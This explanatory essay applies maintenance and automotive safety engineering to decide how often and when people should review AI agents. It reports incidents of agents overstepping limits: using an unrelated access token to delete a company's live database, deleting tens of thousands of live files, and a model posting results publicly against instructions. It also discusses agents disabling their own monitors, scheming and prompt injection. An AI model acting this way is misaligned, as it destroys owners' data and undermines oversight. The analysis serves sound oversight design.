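The article applies this to a structure that is held together by twelve bolts and may collapse if four of them come undone. The collapse would come two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. An inspector has a 90% chance of noticing a loose bolt, and the owner accepts a one in 100,000 chance of collapse. Five inspections reduce the chance of missing the problem to one in 100,000, so they should be 0.4 years apart, or about five months. The usual rule suggests yearly inspections, which would leave a one in 100 chance of missing the problem both times.

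An agent's log can contain early signs too. Suppose an agent creates temporary files and fails to delete them. The log shows the disk filling up 20 days before the database on it stops working. Clearing the disk takes two days, so somebody has to notice within 18 days. The log is long, so a reviewer has only an even chance of spotting the sign in each review. To have at least a 95% chance of catching it, the owner needs five reviews in those 18 days, or one about every three and a half days.

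The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching the failure. But a reviewer who doesn't know what a filling disk looks like in the log will miss it every time. Adding a second reviewer, or a program that measures free space, probably improves detection more than further reviews by the same person.

Nowlan and Heap also give an example of inspecting more often as damage grows. Mechanics examined certain engine vanes for burns every 600 hours at first, then after 200, 75 or 30 hours as the burns became larger. An agent's owner could similarly read its log weekly, then daily after the first odd entry.

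The method works only for faults that develop gradually. Nowlan and Heap require a sign that a specific inspection can detect and a reasonably consistent time between the sign and the failure. A deleted table has no early stage, and a wrong number in a report looks the same however long it has been there. Searching more often for warning signs doesn't help with these mistakes, so somebody has to look for the mistakes themselves.

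### The fault-tolerant time interval

In cars, some faults turn into accidents in less than a second. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, sets the deadline with the *fault-tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition from the standard's 2018 edition: the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that time. Texas Instruments (2023), in a safety manual for one of its chips, adds the reaction time to the longest time detection can take, so engineers compare the worst-case total with the shortest time to harm.

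Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues at the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT calculated the interval for a self-driving car in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020). If the automatic steering fails in a bend, the wheels straighten and the car drifts out of its lane. The car needs 500 milliseconds to become stable after the steering comes back, so the steering has to return at least that long before the car would cross the line.

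| Radius of the bend | Speed | Time until the car leaves its lane | Time left to restore steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 990 ms | 490 ms |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 910 ms | 410 ms |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 740 ms | 240 ms |

The slowest car has the least time because its bend is much tighter. Kaihara and colleagues designed for 240 milliseconds. A system that needed 300 milliseconds would meet the three values' average of 380 but still let the car leave its lane in the tightest bend. Their prototype has a second controller that constantly runs the same calculations as the main one, so it can take over almost immediately. Detection and switchover together take 10 milliseconds or less.

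The time to harm of an agent's action also varies with the circumstances. Suppose an agent deletes customer records at night. On most nights nobody needs them until eight in the morning, but once a month a billing program reads them ten minutes after the deletion. The average time to harm is still many hours, and a reviewer who checks the agent's work after an hour will be in time on every night except billing night. The owner has to plan for harm within ten minutes or keep the agent away from the records on billing night.

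Finding the minimum is hard even for cars. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, complain that the standard requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs but must judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would agree on a threshold beforehand, trigger the fault in many situations and use the shortest time the score took to reach the threshold. An agent's owner could at least copy the first step by deciding, before the task starts, how much damage would be too much.

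The shortest time to harm isn't always a sensible basis for planning, though. For the agent that switched off the backups, it is practically zero, because somebody could need a backup within a minute. An owner who insisted on meeting that deadline would have to have every change to a backup setting checked before the agent made it. The failure-finding interval allows a small chance that the harm comes first, and the owner decides how small. That seems reasonable for a loss the owner could survive, such as a day's entries that staff can type in again. If a single failure could kill someone, as in a bend at 50 km/h, the case for planning around the shortest time is much stronger.

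### Why the formulas fit agents less well than machines

Engineers need a failure rate to set the failure-finding interval, and estimating one takes a lot of experience. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a device that fails twice in a million hours and is tested once a year. The device will pass about 56 tests before it fails one. An installation with 25 such devices will see a failed test about every two years, so its operators can learn the rate within a few decades if the devices stay the same.

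Agents don't stay the same for that long. A new model version may make fewer mistakes overall but also new kinds of mistake, so the old count is a poor guide to the new rate. The rate also depends on the task and the instructions. An agent that has worked for 200 days without a serious mistake on one type of file may make one on the first file of another type.

Nowlan and Heap's advice for equipment without a track record applies to AI agents better than their numbers do. They recommend that operators start with cautious decisions and revise them as they gain experience. They also observe that complex equipment often fails more just after installation, and that a scheduled overhaul can make a stable system less reliable. Testing only by the calendar could miss the riskiest days, so the owner of an agent could treat each new model version as a new installation. The owner would test the monitor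 and review the agent's work more often right after the change, and lengthen the intervals only when the results justify it.

Two agents that run on the same model and receive the same instruction may well make the same mistake, whereas when one bolt works loose, the other eleven are often still tight. A company that runs a hundred such agents may have a hundred wrong records within hours. Chip manufacturers distinguish random failures from systematic ones, which come from the design. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* warns that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures, because both copies would behave in the same faulty way. Comparing the copies doesn't reveal an error they share, either. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. The system treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, so it misses any fault that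 makes both sensors wrong by a similar amount.

Even a small share of failures that affect both a component and its backup can cancel most of the backup's benefit. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three components, and 10% of failures affect all three at once. Those shared failures account for about 87% of the remaining risk. The same method applies to an agent with two monitors, each of which fails on average once in 500 days and is tested every 10 days. If they fail independently, both are down about 0.013% of the time. If 10% of failures affect both, for example because they share a password, this rises to about 0.11%, more than eight times as high. That is still much better than the 1% for a single monitor, but if both monitors run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the second may add very little.

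The calculation for the monitor also assumes that mistakes and monitor failures are independent. A software update can introduce new mistakes and, on the same day, change the format of the agent's log so that the monitor can't read it. An agent with broad permissions may switch off its own monitor while changing some other setting. In both cases, mistakes become more likely when the monitor isn't working, so missed mistakes will be more frequent than the estimated one in 2,000 days.

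Finally, a monitor that is working as intended can still fail to recognise a mistake. If the monitor in the example has a miss rate of 5%, a mistake gets past it about once in 400 days even if it never breaks down. With the 1% of dead time included, this happens about once in 336 days. Testing the monitor every day instead of every 10 days would lengthen that interval to only about 393 days. To do much better, the owner would need a monitor that recognises more mistakes.

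## How does the comparison choose between watching, later review and a check before the action?

To choose between forms of oversight, we add up the time each one takes to detect a mistake and respond to it, and see which totals are shorter than the time to harm.

### Three regions

Suppose one person at a company watches an agent work and another reviews its work every eight hours. The watcher notices a mistake within two minutes and needs three more to stop the agent and undo the step, so the whole process takes up to five minutes. A mistake made just after a review goes unnoticed for eight hours, and the reviewer then needs an hour to repair it, so later review can take nine hours. These two totals divide mistakes into three groups by how soon they cause harm.

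| Time to harm | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|
| More than 9 hours | Later review |
| Between 5 minutes and 9 hours | Live watching |
| Less than 5 minutes | Neither: check the action first, remove the permission or make the action reversible |

A wrong figure in a report that goes out in eighteen hours is in the first region, so the company gains nothing from a watcher who catches it sooner. If the agent prices a $190 coat at $19 at noon and the warehouse ships the first orders at four, the mistake is in the middle region. The next review might come at one o'clock or at eight in the evening, so the company can't rely on it to catch the mistake in time. An email to the wrong customer is in the third region, because the customer may open it within a minute.

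The boundaries depend on the company as well as the agent. If the company reviewed the work every hour and could repair mistakes in thirty minutes, later review would correct a mistake within an hour and a half, and nobody would have to watch for wrong prices. A monitoring program that halts the agent within a second would lower the boundary between watching and a check before the action, at least for mistakes the program recognises.

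*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues against relying on later review of outputs, because AI systems make errors that this review misses. It concludes that people have to assess an agent's work while the agent is running. This objection concerns the miss rate, which the reviewer can reduce by also reading the agent's log. Someone watching the same log scroll past live may miss just as much.

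In the third region, the company has three options. The first is to check the action before it runs. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) holds that a control on consequential actions must pause them before they take effect, and that reviewers need enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. The check only has to cover the step that exposes others to a mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an agent that may be scheming, or secretly working against its developer, while it writes code. Even if the developer discovers this and shuts the agent down, the code may already be in a product. The paper proposes reviewing the code before anyone merges it into the shared code base. The agent can then write code unsupervised, because its mistakes do no harm until the merge.

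The company can also remove the permission, for example by letting the agent draft emails but not send them. A person then has to send the emails, but nobody has to notice a mistake within seconds.

The third option is to make the action reversible, which lengthens the time to harm. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before the agent acts, so that the owner can restore the earlier state if a later review finds damage. Snapshots can't undo effects outside the system, and for irreversible effects the proposal relies on human approval instead. According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

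A saved copy also becomes less useful over time. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole file after somebody else had edited it erased the later work too. The time to harm may therefore end as soon as a colleague starts editing the file.

### The chance that review comes before harm

The time to harm usually varies. A customer may notice a wrong invoice after an hour or after a week. The simplest model, an exponential distribution, assumes that harm which hasn't happened yet always has the same chance of happening in the next hour. If harm takes *h* hours on average and reviews come every *T* hours, we can calculate how often a review comes before the harm.

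1. The chance that a mistake has done no harm after *u* hours is e^(−u/h).
2. The agent may make the mistake at any moment between two reviews, so the wait *u* until the next review is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*.
3. Averaging e^(−u/h) over all those waits gives the chance that the review comes first.

chance that review comes before harm = (h/T)(1 − e^(−T/h))

If harm takes 24 hours on average, an hourly review comes before the harm 98% of the time. A review every 8 hours does so 85% of the time, and a daily review 63%. Daily review often comes too late, even though a mistake waits only 12 hours for it on average, because some very long times raise the average time to harm. Half of all mistakes cause harm within about 17 hours, and 4% within the first hour.

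Irregular reviews do worse than regular ones. A reviewer who alternates between gaps of 2 and 14 hours also averages one review every 8 hours, but reaches a mistake before the harm happens only 78% of the time, because most mistakes fall in the long gaps.

Coming first isn't enough if the repair takes time or the reviewer overlooks the mistake. With a response time of *R* hours and a miss rate of *m*, the chance becomes:

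chance of preventing harm = (1 − m) × e^(−R/h) × (h/T)(1 − e^(−T/h))

For reviews every 8 hours, a two-hour response and a miss rate of 20%, this is 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.85, or 63%. Reviewing every hour would raise it to 72%. With reviews still every 8 hours, a reviewer who missed nothing would raise it to 78%, so in this example eliminating misses helps more than reviewing eight times as often.

The formula assumes each mistake has one chance of being found. If the reviewer also rereads earlier work, with an independent 80% chance of finding a missed mistake each time, the 63% rises to 73%. The higher figure is optimistic because repeated reviews by the same person are rarely independent.

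Live watching involves no wait for the next review, so only the watcher's delay matters. If harm takes a day on average, a watcher who always needs five minutes to notice and stop a mistake will almost always be in time. If harm takes ten minutes on average, the same watcher will be in time for only 61% of mistakes, even without overlooking any.

Maintenance engineers have also compared time to detect with time to harm since the 1980s. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces this work to the delay-time model that Christer proposed in 1982, in which the "delay time" is the time between the appearance of a hidden defect and the failure it causes. In a version of the model in *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013), engineers repair the system when an inspection finds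 the damage or when the system fails, whichever comes first.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, one very poor term can make the others irrelevant. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error, so flagging it sooner would not have saved those runs unless the response had improved too. The sample exaggerates the problem because it contains only failures and so leaves out any run that a good response rescued. A language model labelled the runs, and it reported high confidence in only 38 of its 96 records.

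### Planning for the average or for the worst case

The average times to detection and to harm are a poor guide to how often oversight comes too late. Daily review finds a mistake after 12 hours on average and harm takes 24, so daily review would pass a comparison of averages, but 37% of mistakes would do harm before the review found them.

A worst-case rule requires the longest possible delay in oversight to be shorter than the shortest possible time to harm. Car engineers apply this rule with the fault-tolerant time interval. If every mistake took exactly 24 hours to do harm, a review every 23 hours would always come before the harm. If the time to harm is instead exponentially distributed with the same average, that review comes first only 64% of the time. No review schedule can satisfy the worst-case rule in this case, because some harm occurs almost immediately.

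Between these two rules, the company can decide what share of late reviews it will tolerate. When reviews are frequent compared with the average time to harm, the share that come too late is about T/(2h), so:

time between reviews ≈ 2 × average time to harm × tolerated share of late reviews

For an average of 24 hours and a tolerated share of 5%, reviews should be about 2.4 hours apart. The failure-finding interval formula has the same form because the average wait is half an interval in both cases. The company still has to allow for response time and missed mistakes.

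Sometimes only a few actions can do immediate harm. Suppose one mistake in ten does harm immediately, and the others take long enough to keep the average time to harm at 24 hours. Hourly review then comes before the harm for only 88% of mistakes, and even constant review could not exceed 90%. The company would do better to find out which actions can do immediate harm, check those before they run, and review the rest every few hours. If it applied the worst-case rule to all the agent's work, it would have to approve every step.

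### What each form of oversight costs

Several forms of oversight may be fast enough, or none may catch every mistake, so the choice also depends on cost. Suppose a company's agent does 100 half-hour tasks a day, with several copies running at once, and two of them go wrong. Labour costs $60 an hour. Watching every task takes 50 hours of work a day and costs $3,000. A daily review with five minutes for each task costs $500. The table shows these costs plus the expected damage for three kinds of mistake.

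| Damage from each mistake | Daily review | Live watching |
|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour until somebody stops it | $1,700 | about $3,000 |
| $5,000 after ten minutes | $10,500 | $3,000 |
| $5,000 within seconds | $10,500 | $13,000 |

In the first case, the reviewer finds a mistake after 12 hours on average, when it has cost $600. Two mistakes cost $1,200, and the review adds $500, for a total of $1,700. Watching would prevent nearly all the damage but cost more than it saved. Watching becomes cheaper than later review once a mistake costs more than about $104 an hour.

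In the second case, the reviewer checks the work after the company has lost the $5,000, while the watcher stops both mistakes in time. Even if the watcher misses half the mistakes, watching still costs less than review, at a total of $8,000.

In the third case, watching is the worst choice. The company pays $3,000 for it and still can't prevent the two losses. Leaving the agent alone would cost $10,000, less than either form of oversight, although a review might show how to avoid the same mistake next week.

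A check before the action can prevent these losses, and its cost depends on how many actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded benchmark runs that contained no attack. They counted how often a rule would have paused the agent for approval, mainly before actions that nobody could exactly undo. The rule would have paused the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run. At that rate, 100 tasks need about 157 approvals, which cost $157 if each takes a minute. If the approver misses one mistake in five, the expected loss adds $2,000, for a total of about $2,160.

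Half-hour tasks may need more approvals than those runs, which averaged only seven actions each. The rule would have paused about 22% of the actions. At that rate, with 50 actions per task, the company would need almost 1,100 approvals a day. These would cost about $1,100 and bring the total to around $3,100, still far below the $10,500 for review. But a person who approves 1,100 actions a day will probably miss more than one mistake in five.

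The check also costs less than watching in the second case if the approver recognises as many mistakes as the watcher. A payment to an unknown account is easier to recognise as a mistake than a wrong number in a spreadsheet. To spot the wrong number, the approver would need to know how the agent got it, which a watcher who has followed the task may know.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests limiting the delay from approvals by having the software pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. An agent booking a trip could then keep comparing hotels while somebody checks the flight payment.

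Reviewing more than once a day may cost less than either daily review or constant watching. In this example, each mistake causes a $5,000 loss after an exponentially distributed delay that averages 24 hours. Each extra review session adds $30 because the reviewer needs half an hour to get back into the work. The reviewer is assumed to catch every mistake and repair it at once.

| Time between reviews | Cost of reviewing | Expected damage | Total per day |
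|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $500 | $3,679 | $4,179 |
| 8 hours | $560 | $1,496 | $2,056 |
| 2 hours | $830 | $405 | $1,235 |
| 1 hour | $1,190 | $205 | $1,395 |
| 30 minutes | $1,910 | $103 | $2,013 |

A review every two hours is the cheapest of these schedules and costs less than half as much as constant watching. Moving from hourly to half-hourly reviews adds $720 in labour and prevents about $100 in damage. A company that compared only daily review with constant watching would choose watching and pay $3,000.

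These examples assume that the company knows how often its agent goes wrong and what each mistake costs. They also count only the company's own losses. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a booking agent may cancel the travel of another passenger, who never agreed to the company's choice of oversight. The company should include such damage in the comparison even if it doesn't have to pay for it.

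Mistakes may also come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted agents' errors better when the models took earlier errors into account. Suppose the agent in the first case makes eight mistakes on one day in four and none on the others. The average is still two a day, and constant daily review still costs $1,700 on average. But if the company could recognise a bad day at the start and watch the agent only then, the average cost would fall to about $1,125. In practice it would recognise a bad day only after the first mistakes, so it would save less.

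### Why the time to harm doesn't replace severity

One objection is that speed and severity are different. A typo in a message to a colleague takes effect in seconds but hardly matters, while a flaw in a bridge's design may take years to kill anyone. If we looked only at speed, we would check the message before sending it and leave the bridge for later review.

Time to harm is the time until the damage exceeds what the responsible person accepts. A misspelt word may never do that much damage, so the definition works for typing errors. It works less well for a flaw in a bridge, because it doesn't account for how severe the damage becomes after passing that threshold. A reviewer with months to spare may still miss the flaw, and a 5% miss rate that is tolerable for invoices is intolerable for bridges.

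For ordinary losses, the choice also depends on cost. If the mistakes in the first case cost $500 an hour instead of $50, daily review would come to $12,500 and the company would watch the agent instead, even though each method would detect mistakes as quickly as before.

Expected cost is a poor guide to catastrophes. A one in 100,000 chance per day of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $500 a day, the same as the daily review costs. But a company worth $10 million would not survive the loss. It might also underestimate the risk, because it can lose only its own $10 million and customers or creditors would bear the other $40 million.

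For such losses, the company can first set a limit on the probability, then compare costs only among the forms of oversight that stay within it. Suppose it accepts a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the agent makes a potentially catastrophic mistake once every 100 days. Oversight that prevents harm 98% of the time would fail about once every 14 years. To stay within the limit, it could fail on no more than one in 36,500 mistakes. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 110,000 planted mistakes without a single failure.

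No company is likely to run that many tests. A company can instead remove the permission or limit how much damage one action can do. A bank that requires a second signature for any transfer above $5,000 turns a possible catastrophe into a series of smaller losses. The bank also has to limit the total transferred, because an agent can make ten thousand small transfers overnight.

Severity alone is also a poor rule for choosing what to check. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attacker's hidden instructions had misled the agent. A rule requiring approval only before high-severity actions would have paused the harmful action in 9 of them. Requiring approval before every change would have paused it in 18. Their own rule would have paused it in all 29, but in 11 of those only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. The sample is small, and a pause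 prevents harm only if the person then refuses approval.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Schwartau's inequality and Manheim and Homewood's proposal are earlier versions of the comparison. The closest published rule for AI seems to be in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software. It limits how independently a system may act according to five properties of the action:

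- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- whether and how quickly somebody can undo it
- whether there is enough time for a competent person to review it
- whether something independent of the system can verify it
- whether an attacker could influence it

If there isn't enough time for review, the organisation must either let the system act alone only within limits that a person has set beforehand, or not automate the action. The framework also requires a way to halt the system within the "consequence horizon", which is close to requiring that the response come before the harm.

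However, the rule uses a different deadline from time to harm. Its "decision window" is the time before somebody has to act, for example to cut off a computer that is leaking data. Time to harm sets a deadline for correcting an action already taken. The difference matters in the third region, because a check before the action is only suitable if the action can wait. If waiting for approval lets an attacker copy the data, it may be better to let the agent disconnect the computer immediately and have a person reconnect it if the agent was wrong.

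Other proposals use parts of this comparison. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes monitoring reversible work and referring irreversible work to a person when it is doubtful that the evidence supports an agent's action. Partnership on AI says the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility and the abilities the agent has been given, such as lasting memory or a free choice of tools. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report the total time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review and from review to a remedy. They don't compare that total with the time to harm, so it would show whether a company was getting slower but not whether it was fast enough.

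Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message comes too late. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and only 2 clearly described recovery. Developers may have controls they don't describe, but a customer who wants to compare time to detect with time to harm will often lack the information.

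### Tests of the idea so far

No published study seems to have tested the whole comparison on working agents, though researchers have tested parts of it. A full test would require estimating the time to harm, choosing the oversight accordingly, and checking whether this prevents more damage than another rule does for the same money.

The closest work is *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which draws on engineers' work on inspection intervals to calculate when a user should check an agent during a task with many steps. Checking too often wastes the user's time, while checking too rarely makes errors take longer to find and leaves more work to repeat. The method works backwards from the last step, finding for each step the next check that minimises the expected total time. In a five-step example, a user who has just approved the first step should check again after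 the second and the third, then let the last two run without a check between them. The early steps in this example need more frequent checks because the agent is more likely to get them wrong.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the calculated checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. This supports spacing reviews by calculation, at least for tasks in which an early error spoils everything after it. But errors in the experiment only lost people time, and all could be repaired. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest studying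 mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

*Cadence* (2026) reports a test in which a language model inspected a programming agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed without help, it solved 23.87% with inspections every 3 steps and 14.19% with inspections every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, it did worse when the advice was more frequent. Frequent inspection can therefore do harm if the inspector intervenes in work that is going well, and the dollar examples above leave out this harm. The test measured how many tasks the agent solved and did not measure damage.

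Yan and colleagues model when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand the work back, weighing the burden of supervision against the risk of further errors. Their learned policy did better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout, but only in simulations. They assume the supervisor sees errors promptly, and note that a delay could let errors accumulate and make continuous supervision more valuable.

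*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes an experiment that would compare checking actions beforehand with reviewing them later, though it reports no experiment itself. It predicts that when an agent performs many actions, people who audit a sample of them afterwards will catch more errors than people who must approve every one. If this is right, the miss rate in the formula rises with the number of approvals, and a company could lower it by asking for fewer approvals.

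## How soon does an agent's mistake become harmful?

The calculations so far assumed a time to harm, such as an average of 24 hours. Applying them to a real agent requires estimating that time, which depends on how the damage develops after the mistake. The damage can happen all at once, grow steadily, spread into other work, or stay at zero until somebody needs what the agent broke.

### Four shapes of damage

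Deletions, disclosures and payments usually cause harm immediately. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of agent incidents, including a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. If nobody can reverse such a transfer, noticing it after a minute is no better than noticing it after a day.

Damage grows steadily when an agent keeps repeating a small mistake. Suppose it enters 40 deliveries a day into a stock ledger at the wrong price, and each entry costs $5 to correct. The damage is $200 a day. If the company accepts up to $1,000, the time to harm is five days:

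time to harm = accepted damage ÷ damage per day

Retrying can add to the damage. If a batch of 100 payments fails after the 60th and the agent starts again from the beginning, it pays 60 people twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines test runs in which an agent's code failed after it had already changed something. It checks whether the agent then repeated changes, destroyed unrelated data, or made new changes that the task didn't require, such as ordering everything already in a shopping cart.

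The damage spreads when people or other agents copy the error into their own work. Suppose an agent puts a wrong price in one document, the number of documents with that price doubles every day, and each again costs $5 to correct. The time to harm is then:

time to harm = doubling time × log₂(accepted damage ÷ damage at the start)

The spreading error reaches the same $1,000 limit after about 7.6 days, later than the steady error in the ledger. It looks harmless for longer but then overtakes the steady one.

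| Days until somebody notices | Wrong ledger entries | Copied price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 | $20 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $160 |
| 8 | $1,600 | $1,280 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $5,120 |

(The doubling slows once few documents are left to copy the price into.)

The best-documented slow cases involve ordinary software. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999. Its false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches, because audits took the system's figures as correct. The paper also describes a bug in TRL, a shared library for training language models. One wrong line distorted every affected training run while the usual measures of progress looked healthy. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification.

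Some mistakes cause no harm until somebody needs the broken part, as with the hidden failures that maintenance engineers test for. For example, an agent might introduce a bug while rewriting the code that refunds customers when an event is cancelled. The bug has no effect until an organiser cancels an event, perhaps two years later, and then hundreds of refunds may go wrong in an afternoon.

### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

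PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Our knowledge of the agent's task and the effect on customers comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

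Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, which nobody had to confirm. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

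Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave the widest access possible, and that the deletion ran immediately. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment provider was still billing some new customers who had no account in the restored database, and Crane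 expected that to take weeks to sort out.

Railway later restored the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described it as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but this probably describes the situation before Railway restored it.

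On Saturday the deletion seemed impossible to undo after the ninth second, but Railway undid it three days later. By Saturday morning at the latest, though, the disruption had surely exceeded what Crane or the rental firms would accept, so the time to harm was less than a day. For firms that were open on Friday afternoon, it may have been minutes.

Detection took no more than about ten minutes, and the response took about three days. Somebody who saw the deletion happen would have shortened the episode by about ten minutes at most. To prevent the deletion, a watcher would have had to act after the agent picked up the token and before it sent the command, and Crane doesn't say how long that interval was.

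The case also involved two earlier faults in the safeguards, which did no damage until the agent sent its command. The token had too much authority from the day Crane created it, and the backups were never protected against the deletion of their own volume.

Other owners can't count on the same rescue. On Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the help PocketOS had received (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). According to one reply, the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. Another customer, shkumbin, asked about a project deleted a few months earlier (*Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*). Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after such deletions by users.

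### Other reported deletions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the test folder contained 614 links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the folder, it followed the links and deleted the originals, along with about 7,300 files that it was right to delete. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. It also destroyed the project's stored history, and the developer had no copy elsewhere. The only source for these events is the Reddit post, which is no longer online.

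The agent told the developer what it had done, so detection was quick, but the deletion had already finished. Assuming a steady pace, it deleted about 470 live files a second, so stopping it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of them. Some deletions take even longer. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, an unverified forum post, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that a command that had been running for over 16 minutes had deleted the project's source code. Someone watching could have stopped that deletion, whereas PocketOS lost everything through a single command.

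A deletion can take time to become harmful if the files are recoverable. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, so finding the mistake after lunch was early enough.

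In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported a much larger loss. Its anonymous sources said an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a television competition, from the server of the production company Mastiff. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites an estimate of several hundred days of lost work. TV4 at first spoke of a technical breakdown. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

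TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. But a named broadcaster has contradicted anonymous sources, so we shouldn't count this as an agent's mistake without better evidence. Whoever deleted the edit, the loss was so large because Mastiff's backup had failed. With a working backup, the editors could have restored the season after noticing the deletion. They could at least start again, because the original footage survived.

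### A public post that others had already used

Backups don't help when an agent discloses something. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted them on the contest's public page.

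OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several participants had already seen the method and used it. It lists six successive record entries that cite the post and together lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. For one of these entries, another developer's agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, read the post, adopted the method and credited it.

The disclosure did little damage and probably helped the other contestants. It would have been much worse if the post had revealed a customer's medical file or an unreleased product. The owner can remove the original post but not the copies, so with a real secret, the harm may be done as soon as the first outsider reads it. Closing the post still limits how many more people see it. OpenAI doesn't say how many minutes the post was open, so we can't put a figure on the time to harm in this case.

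### Why incident collections don't give a typical time

If enough incidents were well recorded, we could look up how long agents' mistakes usually take to do harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 and tried to record whether each could be reversed, but too few sources gave this information for them to use it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents and found that reports rarely describe consistently what an agent was allowed to do or which actions needed approval. Bajaj records the hours until detection but not the hours until harm.

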